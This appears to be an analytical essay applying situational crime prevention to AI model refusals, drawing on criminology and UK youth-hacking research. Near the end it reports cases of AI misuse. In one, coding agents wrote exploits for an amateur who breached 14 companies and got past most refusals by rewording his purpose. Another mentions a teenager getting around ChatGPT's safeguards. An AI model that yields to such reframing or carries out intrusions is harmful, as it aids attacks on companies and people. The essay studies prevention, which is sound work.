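# AI model refusals as crime prevention for young and unskilled hackers

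## What situational crime prevention is, and what an AI model does when it refuses

Situational crime prevention is a branch of criminology that tries to reduce crime by changing the settings in which people commit it, rather than the character of offenders. Standard examples are steering locks on cars and baggage screening at airports. Companies that run AI models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, seem to do something similar when they train a model to decline requests for help with a crime. The resemblance matters most for teenagers and other unskilled people who drift towards hacking, because they rely on tools and instructions made by others. Criminologists have decades of evidence on how offenders respond to obstacles in other settings, but there is very little on how they respond to a chatbot's refusal, so most of the argument that refusals prevent crime relies on analogy.

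Suppose a 15-year-old loses a match in an online game and asks a chatbot how to knock the winner's internet connection offline. The usual method is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a connection with so much traffic that nothing else gets through. Many countries treat this as a crime. The model declines in a sentence or two, and the exchange ends.

The refusal has taken away only the first tool the teenager tried. The teenager is as angry as before, and the rival's connection is just as easy to flood. The refusal might be enough if the wish to attack was a passing one, but it might also send the teenager to a booter (a website that knocks a chosen target offline for a small fee) or to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so that its provider can no longer enforce any limits. A different reply might have kept the teenager's interest and directed it toward something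 legal.

### Changing the setting

Situational crime prevention came out of the British Home Office, whose research unit spent the 1960s and 1970s studying programmes to reform offenders and came away with little confidence in them. The unit found that whether a boy ran away or re-offended while living in a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the institution worked than on his personality or background. According to Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, the unit inferred that if the setting governs misbehaviour in an institution, it may govern everyday crime too. He argues that criminologists had confused the question of why some people are disposed to crime with the question of why a particular crime happens. Someone disposed to crime still needs an opportunity to commit it, and a shopkeeper or a bus company can alter that opportunity.

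He defines a situational measure as one that targets a highly specific form of crime, changes the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and makes the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders. The crime has to be specific because even similar offences may call for different remedies. Burglars who want jewellery, for example, choose different houses and travel differently from those who want televisions. "Hacking" is at least as broad a label as "burglary". Flooding a gamer's connection, stealing a game account and breaking into a school network need different tools, so a refusal that hinders one may not affect the others.

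Situational crime prevention rests on the rational choice view of offending, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish. They argue that people commit crimes to get ordinary things such as money, status and excitement, and that doing so involves decisions, often rudimentary ones made with little time and poor information. They distinguish involvement decisions from event decisions. Involvement decisions are about whether to take up a type of crime, continue it or give it up, and they can extend over long periods. Event decisions are about one particular crime, and they are quicker and depend mostly on immediate circumstances.

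If a 15-year-old has already decided to attack and only wants instructions, a chatbot's refusal is an obstacle to carrying out the crime. If the teenager is idly wondering whether such an attack is possible, the chatbot's reply reaches someone who is still deciding whether to get involved. The second case may be more promising, since Cornish and Clarke (2003) argue in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* that moral scruples weigh most before a person is ready to offend.

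Clarke applies situational crime prevention to every kind of crime, planned or impulsive, because he thinks even determined offenders take some account of difficulty and risk. Hijackers are among the most determined offenders, but the screening of passengers and bags that major airports began in the early 1970s helped reduce hijackings from about 70 a year to about 15. Clarke says situational measures often cut a problem by more than half but seldom end it.

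### Five aims and 25 techniques

Practitioners kept adding techniques as they took on new crimes. Clarke listed 12 in his first edition and 16 in his second, and Cornish and Clarke expanded the list to 25, five under each of five aims. *25 Opportunity reducing techniques*, a teaching sheet from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reproduces the whole scheme.

| Aim | Techniques | An example |
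|---|---|---|
| More effort | Harden targets; control access to facilities; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Limits on selling spray paint to juveniles |
| More risk | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Taxi drivers' IDs on display |
| Less reward | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Tags that spill ink on stolen clothes |
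| Less provocation | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Separate enclosures for rival football fans |
| Fewer excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | Roadside boards that show drivers their speed |

The order of the columns reflects Cornish and Clarke's view that effort, risk and reward matter to all offenders. They added the column on provocation largely in response to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that a setting can also supply the motive for a crime.

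The technique closest to a chatbot's refusal is controlling the tools that Clarke calls "crime facilitators", which include cars, credit cards and telephones. When New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, which shows the caller's number, obscene and annoying calls fell by about 25 percent, though many people would have expected obscene callers to be too compulsive to deter this way. At a Manhattan bus terminal, managers reprogrammed the pay phones to block illicit access to toll lines, and a fraud worth millions of dollars disappeared. Applying these results to AI models is a shaky inference, because a chatbot has far more substitutes than a pay phone in a bus station.

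### Three kinds of offender

For whom should any of this work? Cornish and Clarke answer with three idealised figures, while admitting that real people are messier.

The *anti-social predator* has already decided to offend and is hardly held back by scruples. This offender assesses the effort, risk and reward in a setting, and only measures that change those have much chance of working. Cornish and Clarke treat this type of offender as the default when designing prevention, partly to avoid underestimating the task.

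The *mundane offender* is an ordinary person with a conscience and a stake in society who occasionally cheats on expenses or drives home drunk. The status of such crimes is ambiguous, so they are easy to excuse. But the mundane offender is only tentatively willing to offend, and a rule or a reminder can change their mind even at the last moment.

The *provoked offender* has no particular plan and reacts to pressure, frustration or insult. Calming the setting helps with this kind of offender, though Cornish and Clarke suspect that provocation matters mainly in prisons and other places that people cannot easily leave.

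Situational crime prevention uses different techniques to cover all three types of offender. Raising effort and risk is supposed to work on everybody. Removing excuses is meant for mundane offenders and beginners, and may not affect predators. The 15-year-old is partly a provoked offender, because of the lost match, and partly a mundane one, since a teenager may well see knocking a rival offline as part of the game.

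Cornish and Clarke describe the beginner as "unskilled, inexperienced, ambivalent, weakly motivated, easily influenced and easily dissuaded". They meant this as a warning that such people may not be the serious or persistent offenders, and that a planner who pictures every offender this way will expect too much from gentle measures. The description could also fit a teenager asking a chatbot for hacking help, which makes refusals look promising. But refusals may work best on users who would have done little harm anyway. A capable model could still let a weakly motivated person do more damage than they would have done without it, though how much more is an empirical question.

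They are also wary of the word "opportunistic", because every offender takes opportunities and a crime that looks sudden often rests on earlier decisions that the onlooker never saw. The term is still useful for someone who offends because a chance is easy and at hand, and who would often stop if it were not. But some people who type a harmful question into a chatbot may not fit that description. A teenager who does so may have watched friends use booters for months.

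### What sits behind a refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, and it is usually one of several safeguards against misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes these safeguards for a hypothetical developer that wants to show its product keeps the risk of misuse low.

The developer trains the model to follow written principles that rule out certain kinds of help. One filter checks each request and blocks harmful ones before they reach the model, and another checks the request and answer together and can stop the answer. Both filters log what they block. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer suspends the account temporarily, then issues a warning, then bans the user permanently. If the record is bad enough, a human reviews it and reports the user to the authorities. An identity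 check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. To counter jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it learned to refuse, the developer pays people to report them and retrains the model and filters every day.

All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. For *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran more than 20,000 tests on 14 models, with tasks built around romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Only 5 to 7 percent of the answers looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Closed models with safety training refused consistently. Larger and newer models gave no more harmful help than others, so the developer's choices about safety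 mattered more than how capable the model was. The tests simulated fraud without real offenders, so they show what help the models would give but not what people do after a refusal.

Clymer and colleagues ask whether safeguards deter people, and they measure deterrence in time. If a novice needs *r* useful requests fulfilled and an unguarded model can fulfil *Q* a day, the work takes *r/Q* days. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E(r)* days, the novice needs *r/Q + E(r)* days for the same chance of success. The developer compares this total with an estimate of how long such people are willing to keep trying, and works out how much expected harm remains. The method also counts an account ban as lost time.

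This equation expresses the first of Cornish and Clarke's aims, increasing the effort a crime takes. It has no term for fear, conscience or irritation. The model also fits the young gamer poorly, because it covers large-scale harm and counts an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant damage.

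### Where the safeguards fit the theory

A fuller mapping has to account for how each safeguard affects the user. The table lists each safeguard under its main aim.

| Safeguard | Main aim | Nearest technique | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | More effort | Control tools | A lock protects a target. A refusal withholds a tool and leaves the target as exposed as before. |
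| Filters on requests and answers | More effort | Control access, as baggage screening does | A gun in a suitcase is plainly a gun. A question about network traffic may come from a student. |
| Account ban | More risk | Strengthen formal surveillance | The user stands to lose an account, which is a much smaller thing than an arrest, and the threat works only on users who know about it. |
| Identity or age check | More risk | Reduce anonymity | A check that shuts out minors adds effort instead, much like the limits on spray paint. |

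The mismatch in the top row is the most serious. A good lock protects a particular door against every burglar, whatever tools they carry, but a refusal protects nobody in particular. It is more like a shop refusing to sell spray paint to a 14-year-old, who can still paint any wall in town if an older friend buys the can. The shop's rule works when the trouble of finding another source outweighs the wish to paint. Locks can also be defeated. Clarke recounts that thieves used slide hammers to beat the early steering locks in Britain and the United States, and jailbreaks are the nearest equivalent for a model.

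None of the four safeguards lowers the reward. If the teenager does get the rival offline, the satisfaction is the same as it would be without them. The effects on excuses and provocations are harder to classify because they depend on the refusal's wording. A reply that says the attack is illegal and hurts someone removes excuses, as a posted warning sign does. A curt or preachy reply may only annoy the teenager.

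Few AI safety researchers have viewed their work as crime prevention. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, found no criminology articles among the 1,366 references of the International AI Safety Report. Clymer and colleagues cite none either, although their central question is criminological. Criminologists have mostly treated AI as a research method or a means of committing crime, according to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025).

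Researchers have begun to apply ideas from criminology to AI models. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recommends situational prevention for models that misbehave on their own. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) borrows pressure, opportunity and rationalisation from research on fraud to test when models overstep their limits. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether a note about a human auditor makes a model take fewer shortcuts. All three papers treat the model as the suspected offender and don't consider the person using it.

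The closest precedent for a chatbot as a situational measure is in *Online messages to reduce users' engagement with child sexual abuse material*, where Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues use the theory to plan a chatbot that interrupts people who search a pornography site for illegal images and directs them to confidential help. They emphasize reaching people at the very start, before a habit forms. Their chatbot is designed to interrupt these searches, whereas a general assistant refuses harmful requests in the course of helping with other tasks.

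### Three rival expectations

Clarke's theory predicts that refusals stop casual misuse by people whose readiness to offend is weak. If this is right, most teenagers who meet a refusal never carry out the attack by any route. There might also be a diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in forms that the measure did not cover. Some of the effect could come from deterrence, which means that people hold back because they expect to be caught or punished. Deterrence is hard to distinguish from the effect of added effort, since a user who gives up out of fear and one who gives up out of boredom both simply stop asking. When people are deterred, the chance of being caught seems to matter more than the penalty. Clarke reports this from interviews with offenders, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* draws the same conclusion from later deterrence research.

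One objection to refusals is that they only displace crime, meaning that the blocked offender commits it elsewhere, at another time, by another method or against another target. Clarke's *Situational crime prevention* (1980) describes an early version of this objection, in which an obstacle merely suppresses an impulse that returns on another occasion and perhaps does more harm. By 1997 Clarke could answer that studies had generally found rather little displacement. Those studies mostly concern burglary, robbery, vandalism and similar crimes, where switching to a new target or method takes effort, whereas someone on a computer may find another method with a single search.

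*Refusals waste a chance to redirect the user.* The complaint is that a curious young person asked for guidance and got only a "no". Redirection would withhold the harmful help and offer a lawful route to what the user wants, such as practice targets that people may legally attack. Situational crime prevention has used similar measures. Arlington, Texas, reduced the trouble around teenagers cruising its streets on weekend nights by leasing a downtown car park where they could cruise, and some places put up boards for graffiti. Diversion goes further. It steers an offender, or someone at risk of offending, into a programme or lawful activity instead of prosecution, and it is often meant to change the person, which Clarke's approach deliberately leaves to others. If the complaint is right, a refusal with a good alternative should lead to less crime than a refusal alone.

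All three could be true at once of different users, so a single verdict on refusals may not fit everyone. To tell which is true of which users, a researcher would need to know what those users did after the model refused, but a provider can see only what they did next on its own service.

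## How young people are drawn into hacking

A teenager's response to a refusal depends partly on what led them to ask. The best-known British account of how young people get into hacking is *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), by the National Crime Agency, which leads British policing of serious and organised crime. The agency warned that the report relied on only a small number of offender interviews. Its later report, *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), found much the same main routes. Both reports appeared before ChatGPT, so they describe how young people got into hacking without a chatbot.

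### From a lost game to a first offence

The agency's typical beginner is much like the 15-year-old who wants to knock a rival offline, but has often been a victim first. Players "boot" opponents, forcing them offline in the middle of a match, and some of the victims are still at primary school. The victim wants to know how it happened, finds a booter and experiments with it. Some then use it against others, for revenge or to win. Secondary-school pupils start in much the same way after having game or social media accounts stolen, often by somebody they know.

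*Offending and victimization in the digital age* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Holt and van Gelder, 2019) found a considerable overlap between victims and offenders in cybercrime, but low self-control accounted for part of it. Impulsive people may be more likely both to offend and to be attacked, so being attacked may not be what leads people to offend.

Other beginners arrive through cheats and "modding", which means altering a game or making extra content for it. Modding is mostly a copyright problem, and some games companies encourage it, but it teaches coding skills that a person can later apply to crime tools. Gaming forums and hacking forums often share a website, so someone who came for cheats may learn there that a booter can also be used against bigger targets than a fellow player. The vast majority of gamers never take up crime.

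By 2022 the agency thought that beginners often learned to use their first tools from online videos, before talking to anyone on a forum. The tools are cheap or free. Besides booters, beginners often choose remote access trojans, programs that let one person secretly control another's computer. Sellers advertise these tools as legal aids for security testing, which makes them look respectable to a 13-year-old.

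School is another common setting for a first offence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, analysed 215 data breaches that insiders caused in schools and colleges between January 2022 and August 2024. Its analysis, *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025), attributes 57 percent of them to students. That figure doesn't describe hackers in general, since anyone who breaches a school from the inside is likely to be a student or a member of staff. Stolen login details accounted for 30 percent of all the incidents, and students were behind nearly all of those, often after guessing a weak password or finding one on a piece of paper. These cases made up about half of the breaches attributed to students. Only 5 percent of all the incidents involved sophisticated ways around security.

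The ICO describes three Year 11 pupils, aged 15 or 16, who used tools from the internet to break passwords and get into a system with personal information on more than 1,400 students. They said they wanted to test their skills, and two of them belonged to a hacking forum. An AI model's refusal might have hindered them, but it can't hinder a pupil who copies a teacher's password off a desk, because that pupil has no reason to ask a chatbot.

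Few young people who start hacking go much further. For its 2022 assessment, the National Crime Agency looked at 67 young people involved in denial-of-service incidents, and eight of them (12 percent) went on to more serious computer crime. The agency suspects that the main reason people progress is an interest in technology, but its own probability scale puts the chance of this being true at no better than even. Language also limits how far British teenagers can go, because the most sophisticated criminal forums operate only in Russian.

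### How young they are, and what they want

The average suspect in the agency's 2015 cybercrime investigations was 17, compared with 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime, according to Fox News' *Young adults drawn to life of cybercrime report says*. The legal news service Out-Law (2017), citing the same report, wrote that 61 percent of hackers had started before they were 16. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) also gives 17 as the average age of people who receive a police warning, visit or workshop, but that number comes from earlier work and may not be independent of the agency's.

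People referred more recently appear to be even younger. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) covers 1,041 people whom police referred to the agency's prevention programme between 2017 and 2025, and 61 percent of them were under 16. The youngest child referred in 2024 was seven. Krauth's *'I was addicted'* (2026) puts the average age at arrest in the United States at 19 for cybercrime and 37 for all crime.

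Much of this probably reflects whom the police manage to find. British police have often worked through the customers of a particular tool or service. After an operation against one booter, for example, officers visited 28 of its customers, whose average age was 19. People who buy a ready-made attack from a public website are likely to be younger and less careful than people who write their own. When the agency examined 188 people reported to it between 2017 and 2020, almost all of those its own cyber unit had identified were low-skilled, while schools and local police tended to report the more skilled ones. The average age of 17 therefore describes the people who are easy to catch. This is less of a problem for the question of refusals, which concerns novices with borrowed tools.

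The same caution applies to the sex of those referred. Girls and women make up about 40 percent of British gamers but less than 1 percent of referrals. The agency doesn't know why, but suggests that hostile gaming forums may keep many of them away from the conversations where others learn about the tools.

Surveys can include offenders who were never caught, but their results depend heavily on what counts as an offence. A survey published by the National Crime Agency in 2024 found that 20 percent of children aged 10 to 16, and 25 percent of the gamers among them, had done something that breaks the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking. The agency's examples include buying something with the card details saved on another person's account. The ICO reports that around 5 percent of 14-year-olds admit to hacking. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR surveyed 892 students on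 computing courses, aged 15 to 25, and found that a narrow majority had recently committed a cyber offence, a category that included fraud.

The sources agree more on motives. Bada and colleagues report that most people who receive police interventions got involved out of curiosity, to prove themselves or to complete a challenge, and that money was not a priority. One suspect in the 2017 interviews, detained over access to a US government website, said "I did it to impress the people in the hacking community". The motives the ICO lists for schoolchildren are more mixed: dares, notoriety, money, revenge and rivalries.

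Young hackers explaining themselves to police have a reason to mention curiosity before money, so these accounts may make them sound more innocent than they were. The agency has also found that a financial motive is a sign that a young person will progress further.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Criminologists disagree about what draws young people into hacking, and each theory implies something different about how a young person would respond to losing one tool, such as an AI model that refuses to help. None of these theories was developed with chatbots in mind, so the conclusions about refusals below are inferences.

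According to *social learning* theories, which go back to Edwin Sutherland and Ronald Akers, people learn crime from other people. A group gives its members techniques, motives and excuses, and rewards them with approval. If so, taking one tool away from a teenager with hacker friends should achieve little, because the friends will have another and will still admire whoever uses it. A teenager without such friends may be easier to stop.

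The evidence for peers is the strongest of the four. *Risk factors for juvenile cybercrime* (Wissink, Standaert and colleagues, 2023) pooled ten studies of hacking that covered about 72,000 young people. Having deviant peers had the strongest link with hacking, a moderate correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation can't show whether friends teach each other to hack or whether young hackers find each other.

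The theory of *digital drift* builds on the work of the sociologist David Matza, who argued in the 1960s that most young delinquents are not committed to crime and drift in and out of it, often by accident. *Digital Drift and the Criminal Interaction Order* (Goldsmith and Brewer, 2015) applies this idea to the internet, where people can associate briefly with offenders without joining a group and can learn on their own. Drifters have little invested in crime, so a small obstacle should often end an episode of offending. But they also start without a plan, so the next link or video may begin another.

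Brewer, Cale and colleagues (2018), in *Young People, the Internet, and Emerging Pathways into Criminality*, tested the idea of drift on 43 Australian pupils aged 13 and 14. About half had had a delinquent encounter online, which could mean illegal downloading or just seeing discriminatory material, and most of these encounters lasted under five minutes. Technical skill made no difference. The findings fit drift well enough, but they are weak evidence about hacking, because only four of the pupils had got into somebody else's device and all 43 attended one school in an affluent area.

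Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi attribute crime to *low self-control*. They argue that crime offers impulsive people quick and easy satisfaction. If they are right, making hacking take more effort should deter impulsive people fairly well, because an attack that takes an evening of trying is no longer quick or easy, though they might act on the impulse in some other way. Wissink and colleagues found only a weak correlation between low self-control and hacking, 0.13 overall, with 0.24 among school pupils and 0.06 among university students. Serious hacking takes patience, so impulsiveness may matter mainly among the youngest.

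Another factor is *ignorance of the law*. Some teenagers see booting as part of the game and don't know that it is a crime. A bare refusal would do little to stop them, since they could try the next tool in good faith, but a refusal that mentions the law might be enough. The 2022 assessment doesn't make clear how many such teenagers there are, because it attributes this ignorance to "some" users of booters in one place, "most" in another and "a minority" in a third. It also reports a different belief, that the police won't bother with small offences or with offenders so young. Teenagers who believe this already know the law but don't expect it to be enforced.

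These explanations probably apply at different stages. Drift and low self-control both predict that a small obstacle, such as a model's refusal, will have a large effect on a 13-year-old experimenting alone, while social learning predicts that it will have almost no effect on a 17-year-old with a reputation on a forum.

### Growing out of it

Most people who break the law as teenagers later stop. Offending rises to a peak in adolescence and then falls, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt distinguished a large group who offend only in adolescence from a small group who start in childhood and continue into adulthood. Bada and colleagues note that growing up, steady relationships, work and education all seem to help people stop, though the research on this mostly concerns street crime.

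There is less research on how people stop hacking. Loggen, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2024), in *Pathways Into, Desistance From, and Risk Factors Related to Cyber-Dependent Crime*, reviewed 86 documents and concluded that hackers stop as they mature and as they weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. Sarah Anderson, of Edinburgh Napier University, points out that researchers have done very little work on how hackers stop beyond such rational-choice explanations.

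The agency's 2026 figures cover proven offences of every kind after referral. Among people referred at 14 or 15, 19 percent had such an offence, compared with 14 percent at 16 or 17, 12 percent from 18 to 24, and none of the 56 people aged 25 or over. Only six of the 1,041 people had a proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act, so the figures mostly describe ordinary crime by people who once came to notice for hacking and don't show the curve directly.

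Surveys of the general population suggest that most young people who hack stop within a few years, probably without ever meeting a police officer. About 5 percent of 14-year-olds admit to hacking. The agency cites an analysis of the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000, in which 1.14 percent of young people reported persistent cyber offending between 14 and 17. The two figures measure slightly different behaviour, so the comparison is rough.

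If most young hackers stop anyway as they get older, delaying them is useful because some will lose interest before they find another way to hack. Ageing out also makes refusals hard to evaluate. A teenager who gave up after a refusal might have given up regardless, and only a comparison with similar teenagers whom no model refused could show whether the refusal made a difference.

### The groups that recruit teenagers

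A few young hackers do not stop, and some of them have caused enormous damage. Scattered Spider, a loose group made up largely of teenagers, appeared in 2022. It is the best-known group to come out of The Com, a set of overlapping chat groups where mostly English-speaking teenagers and young adults trade hacks, thefts and threats. According to the think tank New America's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime*, Scattered Spider's attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2025 police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old on suspicion of involvement in the attacks.

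An earlier group, Lapsus$, relied on con tricks as much as on technical skill. One member, Arion Kurtaj, had started hacking at 11. He carried out a breach that cost the games company Rockstar $5 million, and in 2023, when he was 18, a court sent him to a secure hospital.

New America's researchers watched forums and talked to people aged 18 to 30 on four continents to learn how recruitment happens. It starts when a young person asks for help with a game or an app, or when a recruiter approaches them in a public channel. The conversation moves to private messages, where the recruiter shares a small script or a link, sometimes without explaining what it does. Simple tasks follow, such as passing on links or running a program, and some people drop out here. Those who complete the tasks join a semi-private group, where praise and a growing reputation keep them involved. The most useful eventually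 move to invitation-only chats, where they have a defined role and do riskier work. The researchers' brief doesn't show how many young people reach each stage.

New America argues that recruits at the later stages are limited by trust, because somebody has to vouch for them. It also argues that AI has sharply lowered the skill that computer crime requires. If both points are right, a chatbot's refusal should matter less as a teenager moves deeper into such a group. The group can supply the tools, and it wants recruits for their willingness as much as for their skill.

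Some hackers who cause great harm start out in ordinary ways. Matthew Lane, one of the people behind the 2024 breach of PowerSchool, an American education software company, told ABC News that he had started with online games and an interest in programming. The breach potentially exposed data on more than 60 million students and staff. Lane was evidently motivated by a mix of curiosity, thrill and money. He described hacking as an addiction that gave him "the most natural high ever", and called his own conduct greedy and rooted in insecurity.

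### Where a chatbot could come in

An AI model can first become involved as a tutor, when a child has just lost a match or an account and wants to know what happened. Online videos already explain this, and the child can still watch them if the model refuses. The question is also reasonable, since someone who asks how booting works may only want to protect themselves. A refusal leaves them no safer and no better informed about the law.

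A chatbot could also be a *tool* that writes code or helps to run an attack. This is of little use to a booter's customer, because the website carries out the attack. It would matter more to someone trying to move from booters to breaking into networks, which the National Crime Agency regards as a marked step up in skill. Refusals may therefore make the most difference to the minority who are already making that move. But these people also have the keenest interest in computing, and may be the most willing to look for a way around the refusals.

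Finally, a chatbot could be a *substitute for peers*. It explains things patiently at any hour without requiring anyone to vouch for the learner, so young people can teach themselves, as Goldsmith and Brewer described, to a much greater extent than the internet of 2015 allowed. It can't give them a reputation among hackers, which many young offenders say they wanted, but it also doesn't introduce them to recruiters. For a curious 14-year-old, a chatbot that answers harmless questions and declines harmful ones could well be safer than a hacking forum. A refusal so broad that it sends the child to the forum instead could make matters worse.

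## What AI assistance gives an unskilled attacker

A refusal can prevent only the harm that the model's help would have added. A teenager who rents a booter can launch an attack without a chatbot's help, so refusing to help with that attack prevents very little. A refusal could prevent much more when someone has a target in mind but can't write the program needed to attack it.

Researchers use the term uplift for how much more a person achieves with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the maker of the Claude models, compares the harm attackers do with and without AI, looking at whether AI lets them work faster, reach more victims or get further into each one.

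Uplift is the harm a person would do on average with a model's full help, minus the harm the same person would do with the next best tools. A refusal that works perfectly still leaves the person with those other tools, so it can't prevent more harm than the uplift. It will usually prevent less, because a model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, and much of what attackers ask for looks like ordinary programming.

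*H₀* is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a person would have done without AI, though police and providers can sometimes see what the person did with it. The best clue is how skilled the person was beforehand, and several suspects in the best-known cases were more skilled than one would think from the headlines.

### Three cases involving Japanese teenagers

In July 2026 Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, a video streaming service, in under four hours one evening in November 2025. He admitted it and said he had no grudge against the company, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026). He had been programming since about fourth grade, and he found the flaw in the service himself. When the company blocked his connection, he continued by changing his internet address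 about 30 times.

Police say he used ChatGPT to create the program. But Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the code himself, found that it ran slowly, and used ChatGPT to finish it in a different programming language. If that is right, ChatGPT mostly helped by making the program faster. Programmers often ask chatbots to translate code, and his request may have given little sign of what the code was for. Neither outlet reported a refusal. If ChatGPT had refused, the boy would still have known about the flaw and had a slow program, so he might have cancelled fewer accounts before the company noticed.

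In December 2025, police served a warrant on a 17-year-old from Osaka, accusing him of using a program he had made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of membership data from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. The program spread to other people. Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he told investigators it was fun to find vulnerabilities in systems. This suggests he was more a hobbyist than a beginner.

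This is the only one of the three Japanese cases in which a news outlet mentioned safeguards. dev.ua's *ChatGPT helped a teenager from Osaka carry out a cyberattack* describes the teenager going back to the chatbot whenever his code failed, changing the program on its advice, and getting around its safeguards. But dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, was reporting at second hand and doesn't describe any particular refusal.

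In July 2026, police arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old who had taught himself programming from about the third grade and once came third in a cybersecurity competition. He denies part of the allegations. Jiji Press's *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that someone had shared the Osaka student's program in a group chat, and that the authorities believe others may have joined the attack, including a boy who was in the sixth grade at the time. The boy seems the most like a novice of anyone in the case, but he may never have asked a chatbot for anything. A refusal could have kept the program from him only by stopping the older student who wrote it.

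In the oldest of the three cases, which involved Rakuten Mobile, police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 (The Japan Times, 2025). Police suspect them of taking out about 2,500 mobile phone subscriptions in other people's names and selling them for cryptocurrency worth about ¥7.5 million. The 16-year-old led the development of a program that logged in and subscribed automatically. One of the boys said he wanted to attract attention on social media with a sophisticated scheme.

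It isn't clear what the chatbot did for the boys. The Japan Times wrote that their program used ChatGPT, while The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) described them as using both ChatGPT and a program of their own. Neither newspaper reported a refusal. ChatGPT didn't supply the stolen passwords the program needed to log in. The boys bought those from someone they had met on the messaging app Telegram, and police found about 3.3 billion sets of login details on their computers.

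In all three cases, then, at least one of the teenagers could already program. A better example of a novice is the man who in May 2024 became the first person arrested in Japan for making malware with generative AI. He had no background in IT, according to *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), a Japanese-language analysis by the security company Trend Micro. Around March 2023 he produced the code for ransomware, a type of program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. He told police he had wanted to make easy money, and prosecutors said he had used an unofficial version of ChatGPT. The court gave him a suspended sentence for making the program, not for attacking anyone with it. To use such code in an attack, a novice still has to get it onto somebody's computer.

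### An amateur with agents

Since then, AI companies have released agents, which are models that carry out a task by running commands themselves instead of only giving advice. The clearest evidence of what agents can do for an amateur comes from the records of a hacker who copied Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the hacker's whole working directory and passed it to the research group OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions.

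BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a hacker whose instructions were vague and full of typing errors. He often named a target and left the rest to Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. He broke into at least 14 companies, according to the logs. He was careless enough to have the same agent edit his CV, and the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

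The agents seldom refused. Claude blocked the attacker nine times and Codex once, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from data he had already stolen, and he got around most of them by describing his purpose differently. BGR reports that only one refusal held, when he targeted the digital accounts of a private individual and their family.

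He doesn't seem to have profited, since the logs don't confirm that he made any money and an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. He also wasn't a complete beginner, since he had a collection of Claude installations stolen from other people. Still, of these cases, this one is the strongest evidence of large uplift, because the agent did most of the technical work and he showed little sign of being able to do it himself.

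### A trained attacker who sped up

In October 2026 Seoul police arrested a 32-year-old man whom they accuse of leading a group that stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. He is a poor example of a novice, because he had spent three years carrying out mock attacks at a security company, as Park (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* and The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) confirms. Park still presented the case as a sign that anyone can now hack with AI, because the man had no IT degree and had taught himself.

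He is more useful as a measure of uplift, because we can compare his record before and after he started relying on AI. The break-ins began in September 2025, when he ran scanning tools by hand. In late August 2026 he started to rely on AI, combining an open-source tool that automates security testing with a coding agent. He used AI to breach 60 of the victims in about 40 days, which leaves roughly 30 for the year before. His rate rose from two or three victims a month to about 45.

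The comparison is rough because he also had a year's more practice by then. Park writes that he had begun to choose targets indiscriminately, so the later victims may also have been easier to attack. AI seems to have greatly increased the scale of his attacks without making his extortion any more persuasive. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and only one paid, sending 300,000 won (roughly $230).

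### Does AI help beginners or experts more?

AI might bring everyone up to a certain level of ability, whatever their skill. Beginners would then gain the most, and refusing to help them could prevent a lot of harm. Or AI might multiply the skill people already have, in which case beginners would gain little and competent users would be the main concern.

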